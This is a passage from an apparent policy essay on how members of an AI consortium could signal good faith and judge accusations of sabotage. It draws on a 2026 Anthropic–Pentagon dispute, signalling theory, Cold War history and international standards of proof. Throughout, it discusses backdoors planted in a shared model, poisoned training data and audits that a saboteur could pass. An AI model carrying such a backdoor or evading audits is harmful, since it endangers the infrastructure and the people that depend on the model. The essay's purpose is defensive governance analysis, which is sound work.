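Lin gave great weight to the accuser's motives. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" in his announcement, and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before the dispute became public, nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any concern that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment.

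The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

The ultimatum of 24 February fits the majority's explanation, since Hegseth demanded that Anthropic sign, not that it keep quiet. The government's later argument that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said fits less well, because in that case the refusal to sign cannot be the whole reason for the fear. Lin also had more government actions to consider, because the California case included Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Fear about the model in the Pentagon's own systems does not explain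 a ban that would cover a contractor's unrelated commercial work.

Some of Lin's other evidence is less persuasive. Lin thought a government that really feared sabotage would not have told Anthropic a deal was close, or later discussed working with it on Mythos, a newer model. But governments do buy from suppliers they distrust when they want the product badly enough. Britain, for example, used Huawei's equipment for years while regarding the company as high risk. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because forcing a company to supply a model against its principles would give the company a stronger motive to tamper with it.

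### A hearing before or after the penalty

Anthropic had no chance to answer the Pentagon's reasons before the designation took effect. In its opening brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) said that it received the FASCSA determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March, after it had sued.

Lin held that this violated the constitutional right to due process. Unless there was an emergency, the government had to disclose its unclassified reasons and let the company respond before imposing the penalty. Lin found no emergency, since Anthropic could not interfere with the models already in use and the Pentagon controlled when it would install new ones. Secrecy did not justify withholding the reasons either, because the government later filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

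The D.C. Circuit decided that the need to act quickly justified holding a hearing afterwards. It also held that any breach of FASCSA's notice rules was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company had responded, and on 3 June Hegseth had refused to reconsider. The majority reasoned that Anthropic, having "already mounted a failed challenge", could not show that an earlier one would have helped.

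This reasoning gives too little weight to timing. Hegseth had publicly called the decision final in February, and by June the government was defending it in two courts. An official in that position has much more to lose by changing course than one who has not yet accused anyone. The California record also suggests that an earlier exchange would have changed the accusation, even if it left the decision the same. About two weeks after Anthropic sued, Michael dropped the claim that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. Lin called the claim a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

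### The appeals, and the limits of the comparison

On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November, and the FASCSA designation remains in force. In California, the government had appealed against a temporary order Lin issued in March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

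The dispute is an imperfect guide to a consortium of states. Anthropic was a supplier with no vote in how the Pentagon used Claude. Both sides were subject to the same national courts and to a constitution that protects a company's speech and its right to a hearing. A consortium member under suspicion would have only the protections in the founding agreement. An American court can defer to the Pentagon because the Pentagon is responsible for the country's defence, but in a consortium the accuser and the accused would both invoke their own national security.

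The disagreement over "manipulate" would matter at least as much in an AI consortium. Each member would want a say in what the shared model refuses to do, and some would openly insist on limits that others disliked. Under the D.C. Circuit's definition, a member could call any of those limits manipulation. Lin's and Henderson's readings would require that member to point to deception or hostile intent, which the available tests can rarely show.

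## How a member can show good faith

B, the suspect in the hypothetical power-grid project, cannot clear itself with a test or a denial. It needs to send a signal that a saboteur would lose too much by sending.

The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in a 1973 article on hiring. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, and every applicant claims to be able. But if a degree is hard enough to earn, and easier for able people, only they will think a graduate's higher salary worth the effort. The employer can then treat the degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, but only because less able people would have found it harder to earn.

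States can also show good faith through costly acts. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, counts an act as costly if it uses up significant resources the state cannot recover or severely limits what the state can do later.

### How big the first step should be

In a 1962 book, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one superpower start making small concessions on its own. It would announce each one in advance and invite the other side to respond, without requiring a response. If the other side reciprocated, the steps would get larger, and the first state would keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. This lets a nervous government begin safely, but a hostile government can take small, safe steps too.

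The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this difficulty in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, two states play two rounds, and in each round they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or cheat. A trustworthy state prefers to cooperate if its partner does, while an untrustworthy state prefers to cheat even then. Neither state knows the other's type, but each can learn about it from the first round before playing the second.

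Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the model into a laboratory game with these payments in the second round:

| Outcome for the player | Trustworthy player | Untrustworthy player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player cheats a cooperative partner | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both cheat | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player cooperates and the partner cheats | $0 | $0 |

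The first round used the same payments, scaled up or down. Suppose the two rounds are the same size and each player has a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy. An untrustworthy player who pretends to be cooperative gives up 33 cents in the first round for a one-in-three chance of cheating a trusting partner in the second and getting a dollar instead of 33 cents, an average gain of 22 cents. Pretending therefore loses money, but it becomes profitable if the first round is less than two-thirds the size of the second. A trustworthy player will risk cooperating as long as the first round is no more than twice the size of the second, so a first round between those limits separates the two types.

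Kydd concluded that a suitable first step always exists, however little the states trust each other, but it gets harder to find as trust falls. If the chance that a partner is trustworthy is only one in ten, the first round must be between a fifth and a quarter of the size of the second.

A consortium has the opposite problem, because its members start with high trust. C was 95 per cent sure of B before the trouble began. At that level of trust and with the same payments, an untrustworthy player would keep pretending unless the first round was at least 1.9 times the size of the second. So a small trial project will not expose a patient saboteur, who will behave well until the model is running C's power grid.

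Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play the game. As Kydd's theory predicts, players learned more from riskier steps. When the first round was a fifth of the size of the second, fewer than 60 per cent of those who cooperated in the first round were trustworthy, compared with nearly 85 per cent when the first round was twice the size of the second. Pairs of trustworthy players did best when the first round was of middling size, but both cooperated in the second round only about 40 per cent of the time. With high initial trust, they both did so at most 54 per cent of the time. With low initial trust, they failed to 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the first round was of middling size.

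Many players were more suspicious than the facts justified. In one high-trust version, a trustworthy player could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating in the first round and 65 cents by cheating, yet many still cheated. Ministers may reason better than the student players, though they also have more to lose. This is a reason for a consortium to agree on signals of good faith at the start, because even an honest member will find it harder to convince the others after an accusation.

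Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, raises a different objection. A state that wants to prove it is not planning an attack must often give up weapons that it also needs for its own protection. Montgomery argues that this is no easier when defence has the advantage over attack and a state could disarm more safely, because all states then choose defensive weapons and a peaceful one has to make very large concessions to stand out. A state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive weapons are easy to tell apart and neither has the advantage. B is in a similar position if opening its data archive to C would expose its intelligence sources.

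### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions helped end the Cold War. In August 1985, a few months after taking office, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. This was close to what Osgood had recommended, but the United States kept testing. Yarhi-Milo judges that Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 involved too little sacrifice. In December 1985, President Ronald Reagan still thought Gorbachev was pursuing traditional Soviet goals.

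The Soviet Union gave up more in 1987 and 1988. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, it agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Savranskaya and Blanton call the agreement "hugely unequal" in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. In February 1988 Gorbachev publicly confirmed that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and later that year he proposed competitive elections with secret ballots and an independent judiciary.

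Reagan's opinion changed in roughly the order the theory predicts. He began to reconsider in 1987, partly because Gorbachev had accepted the American proposal on missiles. According to Yarhi-Milo, the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the proposals for political reform then persuaded Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz that Soviet intentions had changed.

But Reagan also put great weight on things that required little sacrifice from Gorbachev. The two men had long private talks at four summits, and Reagan wrote of a "chemistry" between them. He was also impressed when people on lists handed to Gorbachev began to receive permits to leave the Soviet Union. American intelligence agencies believed that even the INF Treaty had not reduced the Soviet ability to wage a nuclear war. If officials in one government can read the same concessions so differently, B cannot count on a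 single gesture to persuade every member of a consortium.

Gorbachev may also have made his cuts out of economic need. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) argues that economic decline put much more pressure on Soviet foreign policy than earlier studies had assumed. If the country could no longer afford the rivalry, a leader who still hoped to expand might have made the same cuts to recover. Savranskaya and Blanton note that the Soviet side saw even the unequal missile treaty as serving its national interest.

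Some Americans had similar doubts at the time. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 without asking for anything in return. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988) called the cuts "encouraging but vague" and pointed out that they would leave the Soviet bloc with substantial advantages. Ten months later the National Intelligence Council (1989), which produces joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, reported that the Soviets had withdrawn about half of the units and equipment they had promised to remove from Eastern Europe. It judged the withdrawal real, but thought the Soviets mainly wanted to make the West feel less threatened and to keep up momentum towards a treaty that would also reduce NATO's forces. The Soviets had also not been entirely open about adding artillery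 to the divisions that stayed.

Economic need weakens the argument that the concessions showed good intentions, but does not refute it. A shortage of money readily explains the cuts in missiles and troops. It explains less well why a Communist leader would propose elections that his party might lose, although Gorbachev may have seen political reform as a way to rescue the economy. The episode gives Kydd's theory moderate support. The concessions came shortly before American opinion changed, but so did friendly conversations, and a hostile leader under the same economic pressure might have made some of the same concessions.

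### A bond that only an honest member would post

A consortium could create a costly signal by asking every member to post a bond, money that the member loses if an audit flags its work. Suppose, in the same invented units as before, that a saboteur would gain 15 by tampering with the shared model. To keep the saboteur out, the bond multiplied by the audit's detection rate must exceed 15. The bond must be more than about 17 if the audit catches 90 per cent of tampering, and 75 if it catches 20 per cent.

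Honest members sometimes lose their bonds too, because each audit raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of clean work. An honest member's expected loss is 1.7 with the better audit and 7.5 with the weaker one. The member gains 8 by staying in the project instead of going alone, so membership is barely worthwhile with the weaker audit. If the member also lost even 1 per cent of that audit's bond in interest, it would do better to leave.

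A larger bond cannot make up for a poor audit, because it also costs honest members more. With the weaker audit, once a saboteur's gain passes 16, any bond large enough to deter saboteurs also drives away honest members. With the better audit, the limit is 72. C stands to lose 200 from a tampered model, and an enemy preparing for war might value the damage at a large part of that. Bonds are therefore better suited to deterring a member that wants a commercial advantage than one that wants to black out C's cities.

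A neutral body should hold the bonds, and any forfeited money should go somewhere that benefits neither the accuser nor the auditor. If the other members shared it, they would profit from raising an alarm. Richer members need to post larger bonds, because a sum that would hurt a small state might be a minor expense for a great power.

### Taking away the means to do harm

B can also reassure C by giving up the ability to tamper, and the same act may reveal B's intentions. When the Soviet Union destroyed missiles, it gave the West evidence of its intentions and lost the ability to fire those missiles. A new government might have different intentions, but it still wouldn't have the destroyed missiles.

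Turkey's reported agreement to give up its Russian S-400 air defence system is valuable mainly for this second reason. With the system out of Russia's reach, the F-35 would be safer even if a future Turkish government wanted to help Moscow. In the exit calculation, a signal lowers C's estimate of how likely B is to want to tamper, while a limit on what B can do lowers the chance that tampering succeeds, or the damage it causes, whatever B wants.

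From 2007, Britain and Norway studied how a country without nuclear weapons could check that a country with them was really dismantling its warheads. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the research, which they carried out with VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification. Inspectors need to get close to secret components, but the host must hide the design, both for its own security and because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty forbids it to help others build a bomb.

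Their answer was an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a sealed container and reveals only whether the contents match what the host has declared. Inspectors who built the device could make it secretly record the warhead's design, and a host who built it could make it report a match whatever was in the container. The UK government therefore required both parties to have full confidence in how the barrier worked.

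Engineers from the two countries therefore designed the device together. According to NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, they aimed for a system that was robust, simple and relatively cheap. They tested it with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of the warhead material. Since cobalt-60 involves no weapons secrets, they could discuss every technical problem freely.

In a 2010 exercise, the host supplied and operated the inspection equipment to protect its secrets. In return, it agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to a UK government presentation (2012). Random selection makes cheating risky even for the side that supplies the equipment. Suppose the host delivers ten identical devices, and the inspectors choose one to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has altered one device, the inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding the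 alteration. If it has altered more than one, they are certain to find at least one of them.

This calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise an altered device when they take it apart. That is reasonable for a simple radiation detector but not for a large AI model. An AI consortium could still use the method for the simpler equipment around the model, such as the computers that run the tests. It could also copy the use of cobalt-60 by testing its audits on small models that contain no secrets and in which the members have planted backdoors.

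### What members of an AI consortium could offer

Research on AI policy has begun to use costly signals. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such signals create tensions between transparency, privacy and security, and that some audiences may find them confusing. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which is about AI developers, adds the concept of fakeability, meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show.

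**Open logs** would let every member see who supplied each batch of data, who changed the training code and when. They would harm B if they revealed where its data came from or which of its staff worked for its intelligence services. B could reduce that risk by giving a neutral body a checksum of each batch on delivery and opening the batch itself only if a dispute arises. C would then know that B had not altered its archive after the accusation. But a saboteur could accept these terms too, because the log would show a poisoned batch as an ordinary delivery and a search of the batch might find nothing wrong. Logs are more useful for tracing a fault after someone has found it.

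**Limits on a member's own staff** do more to prevent tampering. The consortium could require engineers from two different members to approve every change, and keep B's employees away from the final training of any version that C will use on its grid. Such limits slow the work and waste expertise, and they do the most harm when the restricted member has the best engineers. A determined saboteur might accept them if it had recruited someone on another member's staff or could place poisoned text on public websites that the consortium was going to use, but either method would be harder than tampering through its own staff. The limits would be less insulting if they applied to everyone from the beginning, as did Galileo's rule on non-members, which later restricted Britain.

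**Outside auditors** create a risk of theft, because they need access to the model's weights and perhaps to B's data. Similarly, *Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty* treats a state's consent to verification as an act of trust because it makes the state vulnerable. B's consent is a strong signal only if the auditors have a good chance of catching a saboteur, because a saboteur who knows the test is weak will gladly invite them in. B's offer would be a stronger signal if C could help choose the auditors, and if the auditors chose their tests only after B had handed over its work.

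**Bonds** are harder to fake than the other offers because the neutral body can check that the money is in its account. But they tie up public funds, and an honest government would have trouble explaining to voters why it had lost a large sum to a false alarm. A saboteur could still post a bond if it valued the damage highly enough or knew how to get past the audit.

B could also run the shared model on its own power grid. An honest member that wanted the model anyway would lose little by doing this, while a saboteur that had planted a general weakness would expose its own country to it. But a backdoor that responds only to C's control code would leave B's grid unharmed, so B's use of the model could reassure C more about carelessness than about a targeted attack.

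If the consortium can adopt only some of these measures, limits on staff should usually come first, because they protect C even if C has misjudged B. Bonds and open archives can then help keep out members who would be only modestly tempted to tamper.

C should also be careful how it rewards B's gestures. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a conflict between winning cooperation in the short term and building trust in the long term. If C gives B more access each time B opens another log, a saboteur has a good reason to open its logs too. C could instead reward B with a larger share of computing time or a refund of B's audit costs, and keep the two-member rule for any change that could reach C's power grid.

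## How much proof an accusation should need

C might still accuse B of sabotage even if B posted a bond, opened its logs and kept its staff away from the final training. The consortium would then have to decide whether C's evidence was good enough to act on. That depends partly on the burden of proof, which is the rule that one side must produce enough evidence or lose. It also depends on the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to support a finding.

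When a suspicion of sabotage can't be proved, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. If the accuser has it and produces no evidence, the accused partner wins without having to answer. But if the accused partner has to prove that its model is clean and no test can show this, it loses, even though the accuser has still produced no evidence.

### Setting the standard by the cost of mistakes

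The consortium can make two mistakes. It can act against an innocent member, at a cost W, or spare a guilty one, at a cost S. If p is the probability that B is guilty, acting has an average cost of (1 − p) × W and doing nothing has an average cost of p × S. Acting is the cheaper choice when p is greater than

W / (W + S)

A harsher measure needs stronger evidence because it does more harm when it is a mistake. Suppose that sparing a guilty B does 200 units of harm, in the same invented units as before. The mildest measure is quarantine, which means not using a disputed checkpoint or contribution until the members have dealt with the dispute. If quarantining an innocent member's data does 5 units of harm, quarantine is justified when the probability of guilt is above 5 / 205, or 2.4 per cent. Expelling an innocent member does 50 units of harm, so expulsion is justified when that probability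 is above 50 / 250, or 20 per cent.

The same formula gives C's exit threshold. If C leaves an innocent B, it is 8 worse off, because it gets its outside option of 2 instead of a gain of 10. If C stays with a guilty B, it is 202 worse off, because it loses 200 and gives up the 2. The threshold is therefore 8 / (8 + 202), the 3.8 per cent calculated earlier.

A 20 per cent standard for expulsion is too low, mainly because the calculation compares expulsion with doing nothing. Four out of five members expelled at exactly that level would be innocent. Once B's data is in quarantine, a guilty B can do much less harm. If the remaining danger is 20 instead of 200, expulsion needs a probability of guilt above 50 / 70, or 71 per cent. After taking a mild precaution early, the consortium therefore has good reason to demand much more proof before it does anything severe.

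In weighing the harm of a wrongful expulsion, C must also count what B loses. If C counted only its own inconvenience, it would be far too ready to expel B. Members also have less reason to stay honest if they see the consortium expel members on weak evidence, as in Baliga and colleagues' model of misdirected blame.

Members with different priors also need different amounts of evidence. To get from 5 to 20 per cent, C needs evidence that is almost five times as likely if B is guilty as if B is innocent. A member that starts at 1 per cent needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely if B is guilty. The consortium could avoid this difference by writing the same starting probability for every member into its founding agreement and asking its adjudicators only how strongly the evidence favours guilt over innocence.

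### What the World Court requires

Courts rarely put a number on their standards of proof, but they raise them for graver charges. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers, Saumarez and Volage, struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 mines there. The case went to the International Court of Justice (1949), the UN's court for disputes between states.

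Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines but offered no evidence, and Albania had no navy. Britain also argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Its witness described seeing mines loaded onto the ships a few days before the explosions. The Court was not satisfied, because "a charge of such exceptional gravity against a State" required more certainty than this evidence provided.

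Britain's last argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing. The Court refused to presume this merely because Albania controlled the waters, and held that control did not shift the burden of proof. But because Albania's control kept Britain from getting direct evidence, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided those inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

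The circumstantial evidence was good. Albania had been watching the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers in May. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and must have passed within about 500 metres of the coast. After the discovery, Albania protested about the British minesweepers but not about the minefield, and it opened no inquiry, although Greece had appointed one immediately. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and held it responsible for not warning the ships.

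A consortium could make the same kind of limited finding. It might be able to show that B failed to check its data, or knew of a problem and kept quiet, even if it could not show that B planted a backdoor.

The International Court of Justice (2007) stated its standard for the gravest charges more fully when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. Bosnia argued for a balance of probabilities because the case was about a broken treaty, not a crime. The Court instead required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had happened and that Serbia was responsible for it. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent it at Srebrenica.

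For years it was unclear whether any accuser could meet the higher standard. One did on 19 November 2026, when the Court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. According to *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Becker and Trapp, 2026), this was the first time the Court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) reports that the judges did not relax the standard. They again asked for "fully conclusive" evidence, which in earlier cases had been indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt. They used a UN mission's findings with some caution because the mission had worked to a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", which the OPCW's investigators also use.

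The judges in the Rohingya genocide case split nine to six despite extensive evidence. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026) lists at least 10,000 deaths and about 392 villages wholly or partly destroyed. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and the dissenters thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain what the army did. In *The Only Reasonable Inference*, Klamberg (2026) says the judges agreed that genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable inference but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. He argues that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports the alternative explanations.

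C's only evidence is a single mistake by a model, which an accident of training or poisoned text from the public web could explain equally well. C would lose under the Court's standard, as would almost anyone who complained of a well-hidden backdoor. That is acceptable when the question is whether to declare a state guilty of sabotage, but it would be dangerous to require C to meet the same standard before it could take a suspect model off its power grid.

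### What sport requires after a positive test

Anti-doping bodies have a similar problem, because the athlete knows what happened and the accuser usually does not. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) contains their solution. Sport Integrity Australia says the Code takes effect on 1 January 2027.

An athlete whose sample contains a banned substance has broken anti-doping rules, even if nobody can show intent or carelessness. Fault affects only the penalty. The athlete can have a second sample tested, and if the result does not match, the first positive is not enough to prove this violation.

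The anti-doping body must prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel, a standard higher than a balance of probability but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. When the code requires an athlete to prove something, a balance of probability is usually enough.

The burden of proof can also shift during a case. The code presumes that an accredited laboratory followed its procedures. An athlete can rebut this by showing that the laboratory departed from them in a way that "could reasonably have caused" the positive result. The anti-doping body must then prove that the departure did not cause it. So each side has to prove things it has some chance of proving.

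A consortium should not copy the rule on positive tests. A second laboratory can check whether a sample contains a chemical, but even the stronger audit in the earlier example raised mostly false alarms.

The anti-doping rules on avoiding tests are more useful. An athlete who refuses a test "without compelling justification" commits a violation. Athletes who must be available for testing also commit one if they miss a test or fail to file whereabouts information three times in total within twelve months. Neither violation requires proof that the athlete took anything. A consortium could treat missing records the same way, because it can tell that a record is missing even when it doesn't know what happened.

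### Accusing a government of a cyberattack

States that publicly blame one another for cyberattacks have much looser rules. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, finds no obligation in international law to publish the evidence for such an accusation. It lists 11 states that have said so, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Some states say they must first reach "sufficient certainty" or a "sufficient level of confidence". A state that wants to respond to an attack must judge the evidence as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances.

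These phrases do little to restrain an accuser when nobody else can see its evidence. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr (2020) argues that legal standards should govern public accusations against states, and that accusers should give enough evidence for others to cross-check the charge. Eichensehr criticises the United States, France, the Netherlands and Britain for blocking the development of such standards. But a government that publishes its evidence may lose its source. A consortium can find a better compromise, because an accuser can show its evidence to a few people all the members have agreed to trust.

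ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* summarises a proposal from the same Estonian centre to require stronger proof for more severe responses. A state could take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts short of force, if the other side was more likely than not responsible. It would need "clear and convincing evidence" to act in self-defence. The cost formula also supports this approach, although self-defence is a harder case because waiting for better evidence can do great harm too.

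### Should the suspect have to prove its innocence?

The best argument for reversing the burden of proof is that B holds the evidence. B ran the data collection, so it has the contracts, the software and the staff lists, and C has none of them. If C must prove its case from outside, B benefits from keeping poor records. Requiring B to show that its stage of the training was free of sabotage would give it a strong reason to keep good ones.

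But B would have to prove a negative. After C's accusation, A put the probability of B's guilt at 9.5 per cent. Passing the strong audit would lower that to 1.2 per cent, but passing the weak one would lower it only to 8.6 per cent. If B had to get below 2.4 per cent, the consortium would condemn an innocent B whenever its tests were poor, even though B can't improve the science behind them.

A reversed burden of proof would also encourage accusations, because they would give members a lawful way to spy on their partners. C could accuse B simply to make B open its archives.

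The International Court of Justice has resisted shifting the burden of proof to the accused, even when the accused withheld evidence. In the Bosnian case, Serbia supplied minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out as military secrets. Bosnia asked the judges to make Serbia prove that it was not responsible for the alleged acts. The court declined to demand the full text, noting that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, much of it from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It added only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions. That was little help to Bosnia, which could not know what the blacked-out passages contained.

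An accused state may still need to answer the evidence against it, even when the burden of proof formally stays with the accuser. Myanmar complained during its hearings that it was being made to disprove genocide. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026) replied that Myanmar was confusing the legal burden with an ordinary tactical choice. If the accuser's evidence looks sufficient, the accused can challenge it, offer another explanation, or accept a greater risk of losing. The accuser still loses if its evidence is too weak. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice considered Myanmar's failure to cooperate when weighing the evidence, separately from the burden of proof.

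An AI consortium should divide the burden of proof according to what each side can show. B should have to show that it kept the required records, followed the agreed procedures and delivered the data it says it delivered. An honest member can prove these things if it prepares in advance. C should have to show that B tampered.

### A rule for an AI consortium

The founding agreement should list the records before training starts, so that nobody can later invent a requirement to trap a rival. Each member would keep logs of:

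- where and when it collected each batch of data, and how it filtered the batch
- every change it made to the training code or settings, and who approved it
- every login to the training computers and every copy of the weights
- the checkpoints saved immediately before and after its data entered the training
- all audits of its work, including the ones it failed.

A neutral body would receive a checksum of each log every day, as it would for each batch of data. Members could replace the names of intelligence staff with code numbers if the neutral body held the key.

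If a log is missing, the member would have two weeks to produce it or explain the loss. Without the log or a good explanation, the consortium would quarantine the affected work, and the member would pay to repeat it. A member with three unexplained gaps within a year would lose its right to run that stage of the training. The consortium should state publicly that these penalties are for breaking the record-keeping rules.

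A gap in the logs could also count as evidence of tampering, but only to the extent that guilty members are more likely than innocent ones to have gaps. If saboteurs lose a relevant log 40 per cent of the time and honest members 10 per cent, a gap raises the estimated probability of guilt from 5 per cent to 17 per cent. If saboteurs keep complete logs to avoid attention, a gap is not evidence of sabotage. Outside the agreed logs, adjudicators should draw no conclusion from a refusal to reveal state secrets, as the OPCW's investigators drew none from Syria's refusal to answer.

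The weight given to secret intelligence should depend on who has been able to test it. If C will not show it to anyone, it could justify a short quarantine, which does little harm and does not imply guilt, but not a penalty. If C shows it to examiners whom both C and B accept, the examiners could tell the adjudicators how reliable it is and whether it shares a source with another member's report. The World Court is similarly cautious about material from a single source. Even examined intelligence should never be the only basis for expulsion, because B cannot point out errors in evidence it has not seen.

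The standards could then follow from the costs. The figures below are again invented, and the legal phrases match the percentages only roughly.

| Measure | Cost if B is innocent | Cost of not acting if B is guilty | Probability needed | Standard in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of a batch or checkpoint | 5 | 200 | 2.4% | A specific reason for concern |
| Removal from one training stage | 20 | 20, with quarantine in place | 50% | More likely than not |
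| Expulsion | 50 | 20, with quarantine in place | 71% | Comfortable satisfaction |

If other countries would treat the expulsion as proof of sabotage, an innocent B might lose far more than the table assumes. If that loss were 200, expulsion would require a 91 per cent probability of sabotage, which is closer to the World Court's standard. The proof needed therefore depends on whether a measure is a precaution or a condemnation, a question on which the two American courts in Anthropic's case also disagreed.

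### The rule applied to B

The 5 per cent prior in the power-grid project is already above the standard for quarantine. If the members suspect one another this much, they should hold back every new batch, whoever supplied it, until it passes an audit. This would accuse nobody, but it works only with a good audit. A pass on the weak audit would leave the probability of tampering above 2.4 per cent, so the batch would stay in quarantine.

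Suppose B's batch got through anyway, the model approved the open login, and C made its accusation. The consortium would quarantine the batch and every checkpoint trained on it. It could not go further, because the only evidence against B is that its data arrived recently and that B and C are quarrelling over a pipeline. The quarrel gives B a motive for sabotage, but also gives C a motive for accusing B. A's estimate of 9.5 per cent is far below the level needed to justify removal or expulsion.

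If the neutral body then finds that B's collection log for the batch is missing, the estimate rises to about 30 per cent. That exceeds the 20 per cent standard in the simple calculation, so B would be expelled. Under the rule in the table, B stays in the project, pays for repeating the work and has one unexplained gap on its record.

Suppose instead that the log is complete, but C has an intercepted message suggesting that B's intelligence service discussed the project. The examiners judge that such a message is ten times as likely to exist if B is guilty as if B is innocent. Counting both the message and the accusation would put the probability of B's guilt at 51 per cent, just enough to remove B from the data stage. But C made the accusation because of the message, so this would count the same evidence twice. The message alone puts the probability at 34 per cent, so B keeps its role.

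C might still decide to leave, though quarantine makes that less likely by reducing what C can lose. If C's possible loss falls from 200 to 20, and the delay cuts its gain from 10 to 8, its exit threshold rises from 3.8 to 21 per cent. C would then stay if it shared A's estimate of 9.5 per cent, but would leave if it believed its intercept, even though the consortium had rightly decided that the evidence was too weak to punish B.

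## How accusations should be made and heard

A standard of proof gives B little protection if C can accuse B publicly, be the one to judge the evidence, and punish B before B has answered. Governments have sometimes made accusations of sabotage that were useful to them whether or not the accusations were true.

### The engineers on trial in Moscow

On 11 March 1933 the Soviet secret police, the OGPU, began arresting people over damage to equipment at power stations. They detained 25 Soviet engineers and contractors and six British employees of Metropolitan-Vickers, an electrical machinery supplier. Vessey (2026) recounts in *‘Public Opinion in England Is Seriously Roused’* that the Britons faced charges of wrecking, espionage and bribery.

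Leslie Thornton, the company's chief engineer in Moscow, later wrote that he and the head of the office, Allan Monkhouse, had asked the Soviet trade commissioner in January whether the government had any complaint against the company or its staff. They offered to remove anyone it objected to. The commissioner later told Monkhouse that the police had nothing against any of them. Thornton's statement appears on *British subject by birth*, a website about his life.

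The prosecution relied mainly on confessions. Thornton and a colleague, William MacDonald, had signed incriminating statements under interrogation. MacDonald pleaded guilty, withdrew the plea on the second day of the trial, and pleaded guilty again after a recess. He later told British diplomats that the police had threatened to execute his housekeeper. The prosecution also had a technical opinion from six engineers, though they had worked with the prosecutor's office. They concluded that every breakdown they investigated involved either criminal negligence or deliberate wrecking.

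On 19 April the court expelled three of the Britons and sentenced Thornton to three years in prison and MacDonald to two. It acquitted the sixth for "insufficiency of proofs", according to Papers Past's *Russian Aftermath*, a newspaper report from the time. Britain had bought over 30 per cent of Soviet exports the year before. On 26 April it banned imports of Soviet timber, oil, grain and other goods except under licence, and Moscow answered with its own embargo.

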